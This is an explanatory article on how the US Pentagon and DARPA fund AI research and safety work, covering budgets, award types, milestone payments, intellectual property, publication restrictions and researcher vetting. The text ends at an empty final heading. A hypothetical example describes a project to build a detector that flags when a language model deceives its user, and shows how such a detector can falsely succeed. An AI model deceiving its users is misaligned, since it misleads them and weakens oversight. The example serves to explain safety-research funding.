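# Military funding of AI research and its effects on safety work

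## How military money reaches AI researchers

Defence ministries and their agencies pay universities, companies and laboratories to do research on artificial intelligence. In the United States, this money comes from the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. Some of it pays for safety work, which is research to keep AI systems from causing harm through error, misuse or aims their developers did not intend. How well such research fares under a military sponsor depends a good deal on which office pays, under what kind of agreement, and who decides whether a project has succeeded.

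### Who pays

The best-known sponsor is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which the US government set up in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite. DARPA describes its mission as creating and preventing "technological surprise". It has six technical offices but no laboratories. Its programme managers design research programmes and pay outside teams to carry them out. Congress gave the agency $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the administration has asked for $5.039 billion for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026.

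Matt Turek, then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, estimated that about 70 per cent of the agency's programmes involved AI, machine learning or autonomy in some form (*The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024, the transcript of an event at CSIS, a Washington think tank). The estimate counts programmes rather than dollars and includes projects in which AI is only one component. Turek dated DARPA's first investments in AI to the early 1960s.

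The Army, Navy and Air Force also have research offices: the Army Research Laboratory, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists these three and DARPA among ten Pentagon bodies that take part in the government's computing research programme. The list also includes the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which helps the armed forces adopt AI.

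The military services' offices may give researchers more choice of subject than DARPA does. Granted's *Pentagon AI Budget Hits $13 Billion* says that DARPA has named programmes, while the Army laboratory has an open call under which investigators can propose their own direction as long as it fits Army priorities. This is weak evidence, because the source is a vendor's blog post. Granted's *DARPA & Defense* reports, however, that the Air Force closed its standing call for basic research on 23 March 2026 for a review under an executive order, and told applicants to resubmit.

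According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), nearly half of the Pentagon's basic research money in fiscal year 2022, about $1.56 billion, went to universities, and the Pentagon supplies 46 per cent of all federal money for university research in computer and information sciences. A computer scientist who declines military money on principle gives up access to that share.

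### Basic research, applied research and development

The Pentagon sorts its research budget by type of work, using codes from 6.1 to 6.8. *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022) reproduces the official definitions of most of them. Basic research (6.1) seeks knowledge "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", though only in fields that bear on long-term national security. Applied research (6.2) looks for ways to meet a recognised need but stops short of developing a particular system. Advanced technology development (6.3) builds components and prototypes and tests them in field experiments or simulations. The Pentagon calls these three its science and technology budget. Codes 6.4 to 6.8 cover realistic trials of prototypes, engineering before full production, management and test ranges, upgrades to equipment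 already in service, and software pilots.

In AI, a mathematical study of why neural networks misclassify images might count as 6.1, a general method for making the networks harder to fool as 6.2, and a test of that method on a prototype drone as 6.3.

The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) gives the following totals, in billions of dollars.

| Category | FY2025 actual | FY2026 total | FY2027 request |
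|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) | 2.68 | 2.40 | 2.14 |
| Applied research (6.2) | 6.23 | 7.94 | 6.09 |
| Advanced technology development (6.3) | 9.75 | 17.48 | 17.44 |
| All research, development, test and evaluation | 143.3 | 210.4 | 343.7 |

Basic research would fall from 1.9 per cent of the total in 2025 to 0.6 per cent in 2027. The 2027 figure is uncertain because about $125 billion of that year's request is "mandatory" money, which Congress would have to provide through a separate budget bill. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still described that money as a proposal in September 2026. Congress may also change the amounts the administration requests. The administration proposed about $2.07 billion for basic research in fiscal year 2026, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research,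 development, test, and evaluation*, and Congress enacted about $2.35 billion in the regular budget.

Only a small share of the money the US military requests for AI would fund research on new techniques. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) asks for $58.5 billion for AI together with a project to connect command and control across the services. Of that, $46.0 billion would build computing infrastructure, $6.8 billion would put existing AI into platforms and workflows, and $2.3 billion would go to two command-and-control systems. Research and development of new AI techniques would get $2.2 billion, less than 4 per cent of the total. By comparison, the National Science and Technology Council puts the 2026 request for AI research across all participating federal agencies, including the Pentagon, at $2.8 billion, although the two documents probably do not count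 the same things.

The Army's three budget lines with "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in their names, one each for basic research (6.1), applied research (6.2) and advanced technology development (6.3), held about $68 million in total in fiscal year 2026. The 2027 request includes no money for any of them. The Department of War tables don't include an explanation, and the Army may have moved the work to other lines.

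### The life of a programme

Suppose a newly hired DARPA programme manager wants to make image-recognition systems harder to fool. She has a few years to do it, because DARPA appoints its managers for limited terms ("Everyone is on a clock", as Turek put it), and the agency expects ideas to come from people at her level. Before she can spend anything on a programme, she has to answer eight questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, devised for the purpose. In paraphrase, DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* runs:

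1. What is the goal, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do this now, and where does current practice fall short?
3. What is new here, and why should it work?
4. Who would care, and what would success change?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it worked?

Former managers treat the list as a guide rather than a strict set of rules. Steven Buchsbaum, one of several quoted in The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0*, calls it a "useful conversation starter". The eighth question still matters because it requires the manager to decide in advance what success looks like and how to test it. This puts safety problems that nobody yet knows how to measure at a disadvantage.

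The fifth question covers risks in general and does not specify whose. ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, uses the same eight questions and adds two, one about equitable access and one about how a programme might go wrong once it is in use (reproduced in University of Rochester, 2024). DARPA deals with such matters separately. According to DARPA's *Structured for innovation*, a visiting scholar in ethical, legal and societal implications supports its managers, who also consult potential users and the public while developing a programme.

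If her superiors approve, the manager publishes a solicitation, usually a Broad Agency Announcement, which sets out the problem, the phases and the measures of success. (DARPA's offices also keep general announcements open. In its announcement, the Defense Sciences Office (DSO) welcomes proposals "in novel areas DSO has not considered".) Research teams reply with proposals that describe the work, its cost and the people involved. The teams also state whether they consider the work fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

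DARPA selects proposals on technical and security grounds. Under the award rules in DARPA (2024), the manager identifies the proposals that are "selectable and recommended for funding", and for fundamental research the agency then checks the named researchers for foreign ties. In the later edition, DARPA (2025) keeps the check and lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the countries of concern. DARPA can refuse an award if the team cannot or will not reduce a risk that the review finds.

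The manager often funds several teams with rival approaches. *The DARPA Model*, a book on how the agency works, calls this a "portfolio policy" that helps the agency learn which ideas work, and says the manager may occasionally bring the teams together to share their findings. The teams remain competitors, though, because DARPA commonly splits a programme into phases and takes only some of them into the next, a step it calls a down-select. The decision depends on programme goals and available money as well as the published criteria and measures, so a team can do good work and still be dropped. If a university's part in a programme under a grant or cooperative agreement ends early, DARPA may keep funding its doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers for up to two semesters.

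The programme ends with the final exams that the manager promised in answer to question eight, and it closes whatever the result. Useful tools pass to a military office, a company or the public. A team that wants to continue its work needs a new programme, quite possibly under a new manager with other interests.

### Why "DARPA grant" is often the wrong name

Under the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977, a US federal agency uses a procurement contract when it mainly wants to acquire something for its own use, such as a prototype, a study or software. It uses a grant when it mainly wants to support work that serves a public purpose and does not expect to be substantially involved in that work. If it does expect to be substantially involved, it uses a cooperative agreement. Officials call both grants and cooperative agreements "assistance".

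An "other transaction" is an agreement for research or prototypes that falls outside most of the ordinary procurement rules. Congress has authorised the Pentagon to negotiate these agreements, largely to attract companies that would not accept those rules. The agreements often tie payment to milestones.

People in universities tend to call any of the four types of award a grant. DARPA makes few actual grants. Its main assistance award is the cooperative agreement, according to DARPA, and its January 2024 rules mention grants only for the Young Faculty Awards, a scheme for early-career academics. Companies typically hold contracts or other transactions, and a university group that works as a company's subcontractor may be bound by terms the company accepted. The government has "sole discretion" over the type of award and over whether the research counts as fundamental.

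The type of award affects how much freedom safety researchers have. A researcher with a grant decides day to day what to investigate. Under a cooperative agreement, a programme manager is involved in those decisions, and a contractor must deliver a product to the government.

### Terms, secrecy and the next award

Critics of military funding often run together three different pressures, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

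The clearest terms are the tasks, tests, reports and conditions written into the agreement. Anyone with a copy can check what the team promised.

Written rules determine which research is kept secret. Secrecy affects people outside a project, who cannot examine a safety claim if they cannot read the work behind it. DARPA says it places no publication restrictions on awards for fundamental research but restricts other work where it sees a need, for example to protect the performance characteristics of military systems.

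Unwritten expectations about what will win the next award also influence researchers. Turek said openly that DARPA sets out to shape fields, and that it may fund a programme to create a research community the Pentagon needs. He contrasted this with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of university computing research, which he described as seeding money more broadly. (The NSF has since partnered with DARPA on AI Forge, a joint effort with AI companies and universities.) DARPA's *Commitment to Small Businesses*, a web page from 2016, advised firms to email a programme manager before submitting anything, and to consider how their idea aligned with that manager's programmes. This is sensible advice that saves everyone time, but it also means that applicants adjust their ideas before any written term exists. The effect is hard to measure, because a researcher who drops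 a topic for lack of a sponsor leaves no record, and might have dropped it anyway.

### Safety for the operator and safety for everyone else

"Safety" covers two aims, and a system can meet one without meeting the other. Operator safety protects the person or organisation that directs a system. It requires that the system do what the operator intends, resist tampering and not fail without warning. Third-party safety protects people who neither chose the system nor control it, such as civilians near a target, other drivers on a road, or the public if a powerful model pursues aims nobody gave it.

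DARPA tends to emphasise the operator's needs. Turek described the goal as "AI that we can bet our lives on", but the programme he used to illustrate it, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), shows how much protecting the operator can overlap with protecting other people. An attacker can add a faint noise pattern to an image, or put a specially designed sticker on an object, so that a recognition system mistakes a tank for a school bus or a stop sign for a speed limit sign. GARD funded defences against these attacks, some of which its teams developed with researchers at Google. According to CSIS, it gave tools to the Pentagon's AI office and released others as open source. A more robust recognition system should make fewer errors of both kinds, those that endanger the operator by hiding a tank and those that endanger children by identifying their school bus as one.

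Making a system safe for its operator and making it safe for other people become different aims when the operator wants something harmful. A targeting system that never misreads an image and always obeys is very safe for its operator but does not protect people whom the operator wrongly decides to attack. They have to be protected by the law, the chain of command, or limits inside the system that its operator may regard as defects. A military sponsor has an obvious reason to pay for reliability. It also has some reason to pay for the protection of civilians, since the laws of war require it and mistakes have serious consequences, but it has much weaker reasons to fund research into machines that would refuse its orders.

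## Deliverables, milestones and payment

A military sponsor that funds safety research sets out the team's tasks and deliverables in a written agreement. DARPA publishes most of that text before anyone applies. Its *Other Transaction for Research*, a 26-page template dated February 2025, leaves blanks for the team's name, the goal and the sums of money, and fills in nearly everything else. Applicants may suggest edits, with reasons, and DARPA may reject them. In contracting slides from September 2025, DARPA (2025) said it aimed to "minimize, or ideally eliminate, negotiations". The wording varies by programme, but applicants can expect to sign something close to the template.

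### From task to payment

The team drafts the most important part of the agreement, an attachment called the task description document. It divides the project into tasks and gives the objective, approach, place of work, responsible organisation, milestones and deliverables for each. A deliverable is anything the team must hand over, such as data, software or a test result. A milestone is a dated step at which DARPA judges progress and, under this agreement, pays the team.

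Another attachment lists the milestones and the price of each. Under DARPA's drafting notes, a milestone must mark a measurable event, and its description must show how the team will demonstrate completion. A progress report doesn't qualify. The team also can't divide the total evenly among the milestones, because each payment has to reflect the cost of that piece of work. In one of DARPA's examples, a chemistry team designs candidate molecules and shows in simulation that they change shape under near-infrared light and bind to a target protein. Another example is a kick-off meeting where the team presents its plan, its staff and the risks, so the team can receive its first payment before it has any research results.

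Payment then goes as follows.

1. The team submits a report showing that it has reached the milestone.
2. A DARPA official, the agreements officer's representative, accepts or rejects it in writing, within 15 days where practicable. A rejection has to list the deficiencies.
3. After acceptance the team sends an invoice, and the government pays within 30 days of accepting it.

The price is fixed, so a team that underestimates the work pays the extra cost. DARPA owes only the money it has formally committed to the agreement. It may commit the total in instalments, so at first it may owe much less than $3 million on a "$3 million award".

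The representative compares the team's report with the task description. The procedure includes no separate judgement of whether the result is important or whether the task was the right one. DARPA officials can raise these questions at the annual review of the programme plan, but they can only make recommendations, and the team remains responsible for technical planning and execution.

Besides milestone reports, the team must submit a technical status report within 90 days of the start and further ones throughout the project. These have to cover "all problems" as well as progress, which matters for safety work because a team that discovers its method doesn't work must tell DARPA. The team sends a final report to DARPA and to the Defense Technical Information Center, the Pentagon's archive of research reports. It also writes a short summary of what the technology offers the military and commercial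 sectors, so even a team studying, say, the theory of machine deception has to end its project by describing the military benefit.

### Changing course and stopping

If early results suggest a better plan, the team sends DARPA a written proposal that justifies the change and explains how it would affect the research, schedule and cost. The representative reviews the proposal, but only the agreements officer, who has legal authority over the award, can make the change. The government does not have to pay for a new or altered milestone until the officer has formally revised the milestone schedule.

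The team has to consent to any change that is more than administrative, so DARPA can't add tasks on its own either. DARPA's *SBIR Sample OT for Prototypes*, written for small businesses, already had much the same wording in 2016.

Versions of DARPA's *Other Transaction for Research* template differ on how firmly a team promises results. In the February 2025 version, the annual plan "commits the Performer to meet specific performance objectives", although another clause describes the duty as "best research effort". Another version commits the team only to use its best efforts to meet the objectives. Under either wording, a team that makes an honest effort and fails is probably not in breach, but DARPA pays only for milestones the team has reached.

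The template has two alternative termination clauses, and the choice depends on whether the team contributes its own resources, known as cost sharing. Without cost sharing, DARPA may end the agreement for any reason by written notice after consulting the team. The team may only ask to leave, with 60 days' notice, and DARPA may refuse. If the agreement ends, the two sides should negotiate a settlement, which can include commitments the team cannot cancel, such as a prepaid lease on computing equipment.

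Under a cost-sharing agreement, either side may end the work if it reasonably determines that the work "will not produce beneficial results". This is more balanced, and it suits research that turns out to rest on a mistake. But if the team decides to stop, the government owes it nothing beyond the last milestone completed and paid.

If DARPA and the team disagree, a senior DARPA procurement official and a senior executive from the team try to reach a joint decision. If they can't, DARPA's deputy director or a designee decides, and the decision is final as far as the law permits. Neither side can claim more in damages than DARPA had paid out when the dispute arose.

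### Who owns the results

The team keeps the patents on its inventions if it discloses them and files on time. The government receives a permanent, free licence to use each invention anywhere in the world, or to have others use it on the government's behalf.

DARPA also keeps march-in rights, which let it make an invention's owner license the invention to someone else. It may use them when the owner isn't putting the invention to practical use or when health or safety needs would otherwise go unmet. In principle, this could help AI safety. If a company patented a safeguard with DARPA money and then didn't use it, DARPA could make the company license it to another firm, though the clause doesn't require DARPA to do so.

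Data, which under the agreement includes software, comes with "government purpose rights". The government may use, copy and disclose it, and let others do so, but only for government purposes. Under the February 2025 template, DARPA may also, for a period after the project ends, demand any data the team generated and take unlimited rights in it, which allow use for any purpose. (The template gives the period as "3" with no unit, presumably years.) The version of DARPA's *Other Transaction for Research* for MARRS, a nuclear fusion programme, allows the same demand but gives the government only government purpose rights. The difference comes from one sentence, so a team with valuable software may want to check which version it has.

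A team can list software or data that it will deliver with restrictions and state the grounds for them. But the patent and data articles don't let it rule out particular government uses of what it develops under the award. For example, researchers who work out how to keep a drone's controller within its instructions cannot stop the government from using the method on an armed drone.

They also need DARPA's consent, with at least 60 days' notice, before they license the technology to a foreign firm or institution, including a foreign government agency. A team that wanted to license a testing tool to the British government's AI Security Institute would probably have to ask first. If a team transfers the technology without approval, it must refund what DARPA paid for it.

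DARPA can also set different terms for intellectual property. For AI Forge, its joint effort with the NSF, it intends participants to share the intellectual property from projects among themselves, preferably under open-source licences. That arrangement would be better for outside safety researchers who want to use or check the results.

### Phases, options and cuts

DARPA often commits only to a programme's first phase and sets a price for the second as an option. The cover page of the MARRS template has a line for "Phase 2, Option 1 (Unexercised)" with a blank for the amount. DARPA may exercise the option if funds are available. Under the February 2025 template, DARPA can require the team to carry out the second phase, whereas under the MARRS template both sides must agree.

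Options make it easy to cut the number of teams. If DARPA pays five teams for a first phase and exercises its options on only three, the other two agreements expire without being terminated, so those teams have no settlement to negotiate and very little to dispute.

Each team also describes and prices its second phase before starting the first. The parties can later revise the amounts and dates if both agree, but they work from that original plan.

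At universities, a funding cut most affects students and junior researchers. DARPA says it offers them up to two more semesters' pay if the university first makes reasonable efforts to find them other work and each person proposes research and a final deliverable for the extra period. The model other transaction agreement has no equivalent clause.

### What a grantee owes

Pentagon research grants and cooperative agreements follow another document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Research and Development (R&D) General Terms and Conditions* (2025). Each funding office can adjust these terms. The Office of Naval Research's *ONR Addendum to the DoD R&D General Terms and Conditions* (2025), for instance, adds to some articles and makes certain provisions inapplicable in some circumstances.

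Unless an award provides otherwise, a grantee can draw money in advance, as often as it likes, about ten days before it expects to spend it. The Pentagon may withhold payment during the project only if the grantee has broken the law or the award's terms, the grantee has an overdue debt to the government, or officials attached special conditions after a risk review before the award, so disappointing results alone are not grounds for withholding it. In return, the grantee may not make a profit, whereas many DARPA solicitations set a reasonable range for profit in advance.

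A grantee needs the grants officer's approval for these changes, among others:

- a change in the project's scope or objective, even if the budget stays the same
- the replacement of a key person named in the award
- the lead researcher's absence from the project for more than three months, or a 25 per cent cut in the time he or she gives it
- the transfer of part of the research to another organisation that the approved budget did not include
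- additional federal money.

The officer has 30 days to approve or refuse a request, or to tell the grantee when to expect a decision. A grantee doesn't need permission to carry unspent money into the next budget period, buy equipment for the project at up to $25,000 an item, or, at its own risk, begin spending up to 90 days before the official start.

A change of method is not on the list of changes that need approval, so the researcher can replace one technique with another as long as the scope and objective stay the same. A broadly worded objective leaves more room for such changes, so it makes sense for applicants to write one.

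If the research fails, the grantee must still write its final reports, account for its spending and return any unspent cash, but it doesn't have to repay legitimate costs. If the grantee breaks the rules, the Pentagon may add conditions to the award under the older standard wording in *Appendix C to Part 1136*, republished by the website CustomsMobile. A sponsor can also terminate a grant.

### An invented example

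In a hypothetical project, a team receives $3 million for one year to build a detector that reads a language model's internal activity and flags when the model is deceiving its user. The plan has four milestones.

| Due | Milestone | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Month 2 | Kick-off meeting, staff in place, test plan | $0.5 million |
| Month 4 | Working detector for one model, with results on an agreed set of questions | $0.7 million |
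| Month 8 | Detector catches 90 per cent of planted deceptions in three new models | $1.0 million |
| Month 12 | Final demonstration, software and final report | $0.8 million |

The first two milestones go well. In month five a doctoral student rewords the test questions, and the detector's accuracy falls to chance. Its good results in month four came from recognising how the team phrased the questions that invited deception, not from detecting deception itself. By now the team has spent $1.4 million, including $0.2 million towards the third milestone.

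Under the milestone agreement without cost sharing, DARPA has paid $1.2 million. The team keeps this money because the template has no clause requiring repayment when later work undermines a milestone that DARPA accepted. The team bears the risk for the $0.2 million. The remaining $1.8 million depends on milestones that the team can't honestly meet with the detector.

The team has to disclose the problem in its next status report. It then proposes a new third milestone, such as a set of test questions that exposes this kind of false success, together with results for several published detectors. This may well be more useful than the original plan. If the agreements officer takes two months to approve the change, the team has to find about half a million dollars for salaries and computing, with no guarantee that the revised price will cover it. DARPA may instead terminate the agreement and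 keep the $1.8 million, minus whatever the two sides agree on for unfinished work. If the team wants to stop, it has to ask DARPA to end the agreement.

Under a grant, the whole $1.4 million is covered if the team spent it on allowable costs. What the team can do next depends on how the award states the objective. If the objective is "to find out whether a model's internal activity reveals deception", the student's discovery is part of the answer, and the team can start on a different method immediately. If the objective is "to build a detector", a study of why detectors fail probably changes it, and the team has to write to the grants officer. While it waits, it can keep charging the grant for work within the old objective, such as documenting what went wrong. If everyone agrees to stop, the team refunds any advance it hasn't spent, and the Pentagon keeps the other $1.6 million.

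The sponsor can save most of the unspent money either way. The awards differ in who pays for the weeks around the discovery and who decides what the team does afterwards.

### The case for milestones and the case against

The obvious argument for paying by milestone is accountability, since the money is public and an official has to verify a result before most of the money is paid. A grantee also reports on its progress, but its payments don't depend on what the reports contain, so a team attached to a bad idea can spend the full sum on it. Tying payments to regular tests should expose some bad ideas sooner, and DARPA can then spend the remaining money on a rival approach. Milestones also give the team some protection, because DARPA has to explain a rejection in writing and can't expand the work without the team's consent.

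The weakness is that the team chooses its targets when it knows least about the problem. In the invented case, the year's most valuable finding was that a plausible safety tool did not work, and the schedule included no payment for that finding. Worse, the detector might still have passed in month eight if the team had phrased the new test questions in the old way. A team that kept quiet would have broken its duty to report problems but collected $1 million, and the official verifying the milestone might not have noticed. Even honest applicants have a reason to propose targets they already know how to hit.

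The Pentagon's grant rules reflect some caution about fixed prices for research. Under a regulation that CustomsMobile reproduces, an office's general terms "should never authorize" grantees to use fixed-amount subawards for basic or applied research. A subaward passes part of the research to another organisation, so a university with a Pentagon grant has no standing permission to pay a partner fixed sums for research, although DARPA itself pays fixed sums for research directly. The rule probably exists because nobody can price research reliably in advance. It suggests that officials know of the difficulty, but it doesn't show that fixed payments produce worse science.

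Showing that would require comparing similar projects under both kinds of award. A fair comparison is hard to set up because DARPA chooses the type of award, presumably with the type of work in mind. Much also depends on how readily DARPA's officials agree to revise a schedule, which can't be learned from the templates. The team in the example loses a few weeks if its agreements officer is quick and open-minded, but if the officer is slow, it may lose the project or decide that it is safer not to reword the questions.

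Milestones probably do the least harm where people already agree on what counts as failure. For example, GARD, the programme on defending image-recognition systems against deception, could give its teams attacks to defend against. Milestones are a poor fit where researchers are still working out what to measure, as in ASIMOV, DARPA's programme on benchmarks for the ethics of autonomous military systems.

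A team can reduce the problem by drafting the schedule carefully. DARPA's notes require a milestone to be a measurable event, and running an experiment can qualify whatever the result. If the month-eight milestone had read "test the detector on reworded questions and on three new models, and deliver the results", the team could have reported that the detector failed and still collected its $1 million.

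## Publication rules and secrecy

A team that reports a failed detector to DARPA has met its obligation under the agreement, but other researchers learn of the failure only if the team is allowed to publish it. That depends on how the award classifies the research.

### Four levels of openness

Fundamental research is the most open kind of research. DARPA still quotes the definition in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985. The definition covers basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production, whose results companies and governments ordinarily restrict.

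Restricted unclassified research contains no official secrets, but the terms of the award require the team to get the sponsor's permission before publishing it. Under DARPA's standard clause, a team may share what it develops only with its own members and sub-awardees until DARPA's Public Release Center approves wider release in writing.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that the government holds, or that someone creates or holds on its behalf, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protecting. Holders must keep it on secure systems and share it only for a lawful government purpose. Restricted projects often produce CUI, but the label applies to information rather than whole projects, so a fundamental project can also receive some. For example, a fundamental project that receives CUI images from a military sensor must protect the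 images but can still publish its own findings.

Classified research involves information that could damage national security if released, in the judgement of an official authorized to classify it. Only people with a security clearance and a need for the information may see it, and leaking it can be a crime.

The same line of safety research could fall under any of the four, as these invented examples show.

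| Level | What creates the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research | No limit beyond normal scientific practice | A general study of why neural networks misread images in fog |
| Restricted unclassified research | A clause in the award | Tests of a fix for the problem on a prototype drone |
| Controlled unclassified information | A law, regulation or government-wide policy | Technical data on the drone's camera |
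| Classified research | An official's decision to classify | The error rate of a targeting system in combat |

### Who decides what is fundamental

DARPA promises that its awards for fundamental research will be "free from publication restrictions, export controls and citizenship requirements". The last two freedoms depend on the first. Under US export rules, showing controlled technical information to a foreign citizen counts as an export, even in an American laboratory, and may need a licence. Information that results from fundamental research is generally exempt as long as the team is free to publish it. A university that gives a sponsor a veto over publication can lose the exemption, and may then have to keep a doctoral student from China or Iran off the project.

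The Pentagon has also promised not to restrict the results of fundamental research unless it classifies the research or a statute, regulation or executive order requires the restriction. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*, John Young, then a senior Pentagon official, made this promise in a memo responding to complaints from universities and companies about new limits after the attacks of September 2001.

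But the promise covers only fundamental research, and the government decides what qualifies. DARPA's exceptions cover national security and, in rare cases, projects that would probably reveal manufacturing technologies critical to defence or how well a military system performs. The performance exception is the important one for safety research because safety findings can also be performance characteristics, such as the rate at which a drone mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. Publication can be restricted even when the subject sounds academic, as it is for ASIMOV, the programme on the ethics of autonomous military systems.

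DARPA sometimes expects fundamental research but selects a proposal that doesn't qualify. Either DARPA and the team then revise the tasks until they qualify, or the team accepts restrictions to get the award.

A single project can contain both open and restricted work. Suppose a company wins a restricted award to build navigation software for a military drone, and it hires a university group to study why neural networks fail in fog. The company has to explain in its proposal why the university's part is fundamental research. If the company and the university agree that it is, and the Pentagon's contracting office certifies this, DARPA places no restrictions on the university's work. The group can then publish its study of fog, while the company still needs permission to publish anything about the drone. The university should settle the question before it signs, because otherwise the restrictions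 in the company's agreement may apply to it too. A university can also lead an open project in which a company does a restricted part.

### A paper under review

Suppose the university group finds that, in fog, the networks are most confident when they are wrong. If the work is fundamental research, the group can send its paper to a conference without DARPA's review, because a 2016 Pentagon instruction exempts such papers. But DARPA's guidance is confusing. DARPA states the exemption, then tells teams to request approval for "all material intended for open publication", under a heading that names both fundamental and non-fundamental research. The specific exemption presumably takes precedence, but a cautious university might request approval anyway and lose some weeks.

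If the work is restricted, the paper takes a longer route.

1. The group finishes the paper at least three weeks before it wants to release it. Conference reviewers are outsiders, so it would be safest to get approval before submitting the paper, not just before presenting it.
2. It emails the paper to the Public Release Center with a form. The request gives the title, the authors, a plain description of about 30 words, the event and its date, the programme manager and the award number.
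3. DARPA carries out a security and policy review. It asks for three weeks' notice but doesn't promise an answer in that time, and a team that wants a faster one has to justify the request.
4. If DARPA approves, the group submits the paper. A peer-reviewed article needs no disclaimer, but slides or a web page must state that the views are the authors' own.

A three-week wait for approval is a short delay for a journal article. It causes more trouble in machine learning, where conferences have fixed deadlines and researchers tend to run experiments until the last night. A group that finds a flaw in its method a week before the deadline may have to choose between submitting the approved version, which it now knows is wrong, and missing the conference.

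Press releases and other publicity need DARPA's approval even when the research is fundamental. The group could publish its fog paper without approval, but the university would need approval for a press release about it. This restriction matters if the people who most need the warning are drone manufacturers who don't read conference papers.

### How universities separate restricted work

Carnegie Mellon University, which has long done AI research with Pentagon funding, requires freedom to publish by default and places restricted work in separate units. The best known is the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre the university runs for the Pentagon. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology similarly carries out classified projects at Lincoln Laboratory, away from its main campus.

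Universities have practical reasons for such rules besides a belief in open science. Doctoral students need to publish, many of them are foreign citizens, and the export exemption depends on the freedom to publish. Separate units let a university accept restricted funding without making every department check its researchers' citizenship.

The separation between open departments and units that accept publication restrictions also affects which safety research outsiders can read. Open departments tend to produce general methods, while restricted units are better placed to test real military systems. A campus researcher can publish a new way to measure a neural network's confidence and never learn that the method failed when a nearby restricted unit tested it on a drone.

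### Checks on researchers' foreign ties

DARPA sets no citizenship requirement for fundamental research, but it checks the main researchers' foreign ties before making an award. The researchers disclose their appointments and sources of support on standard forms, which DARPA compares with public government lists and a Pentagon document called the decision matrix. A university that loses an award because of this check can challenge the decision, and DARPA then refers the dispute to the Pentagon's research and engineering office for mediation.

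The checks continue after the award, and adding a key researcher requires a new review. If the university learns that someone on the project may have a prohibited tie, it has five business days to tell the government, which then has 30 business days to investigate. If the university hears nothing in that time, it may presume the government sees no threat.

The current matrix, which the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 March, covers foreign recruitment programmes, funding, patents and links to organisations on any of 13 government lists. A researcher who takes part in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program" cannot receive an award. These foreign-sponsored schemes reward researchers for acts such as handing over intellectual property without permission or hiding the relationship. The Pentagon also can't fund university research that involves collaboration with a listed organisation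 or uses its equipment, although an official may waive part of the ban on collaboration case by case.

The Pentagon treats co-authorship more leniently. Suppose a safety researcher wrote a paper in 2023 with a colleague at a Chinese university, and the university is on one of the lists when the Pentagon reviews her proposal in 2026. The Pentagon requires some step to reduce the risk, even if the university was added to the list after the paper appeared, but it can't refuse funding because of the co-authorship alone.

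The Pentagon has struggled to carry out these checks. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025) contained classified information, and the public learned its main findings after Defense News obtained the report through a records request. According to C4ISRNET's *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026), the inspectors found that the Pentagon had two people overseeing more than 27,000 academic research awards and had not asked for more staff. About 80 per cent of the Air Force transactions in the inspectors' sample lacked documents that could reveal a conflict of interest. The Air Force and DARPA also told the inspectors that they had not done the required annual check for banned recruitment programmes.

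When asked about extra staff, a Pentagon official pointed to a January 2026 memo on automated vetting. It directs the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to identify tools for vetting researchers and monitoring them continuously, and to create a common database of research grants. The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* provides for such tools only "where practicable", and adds annual spot checks and more training for staff. The automated vetting is still a plan to find and build tools, not a working system.

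Some evidence already shows how AI-assisted screening can go wrong. In September 2025, a House of Representatives committee used AI tools for part of a report alleging that the Pentagon had subsidised 1,400 papers involving partnerships with the Chinese government. C4ISRNET found two errors. The report named a Wuhan laboratory as the sponsor of nine essays when the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal money. It also counted a Chinese military-affiliated author's paper as Pentagon-funded because the paper cited Pentagon-funded work. Two errors don't give an error rate for 1,400 papers, and the Pentagon's tools may be better. But in both cases the report mistook a mention of an organisation for a relationship with it, which is easy to do when using a database of publications.

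David Cattler, who ran the Pentagon's security-clearance agency until September 2025, thinks automation would help human reviewers find the important cases among many duplicate alerts. The old arrangement is hard to defend, since it had two overseers for 27,000 awards. The more serious objection to automation is a lack of transparency. The Pentagon publishes the matrix but told C4ISRNET that it doesn't disclose how it weighs the criteria, so a researcher flagged by a tool may not know what to contest. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the Pentagon and four other agencies had applied safeguards against discrimination in their research security programmes "to varying degrees".

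In these 2025 and 2026 changes, the Pentagon tightened the rules about whom researchers may work with and what equipment they may use, but it did not alter the rule on publishing. DARPA still posts its promise, and the 2026 matrix still takes its definition of fundamental research from NSDD-189. In *Department of Defense (DoW) Updated Risk Matrix* (2026), the University of Illinois warned staff that the update to the matrix was more substantial than earlier ones. Congress could go further by passing the SAFE Research Act, which would bar federal money for scientists whose work with foreign adversaries may pose a security risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s committee determines DOD fails to protect taxpayer-funded defense research*.

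### What secrecy does to safety research

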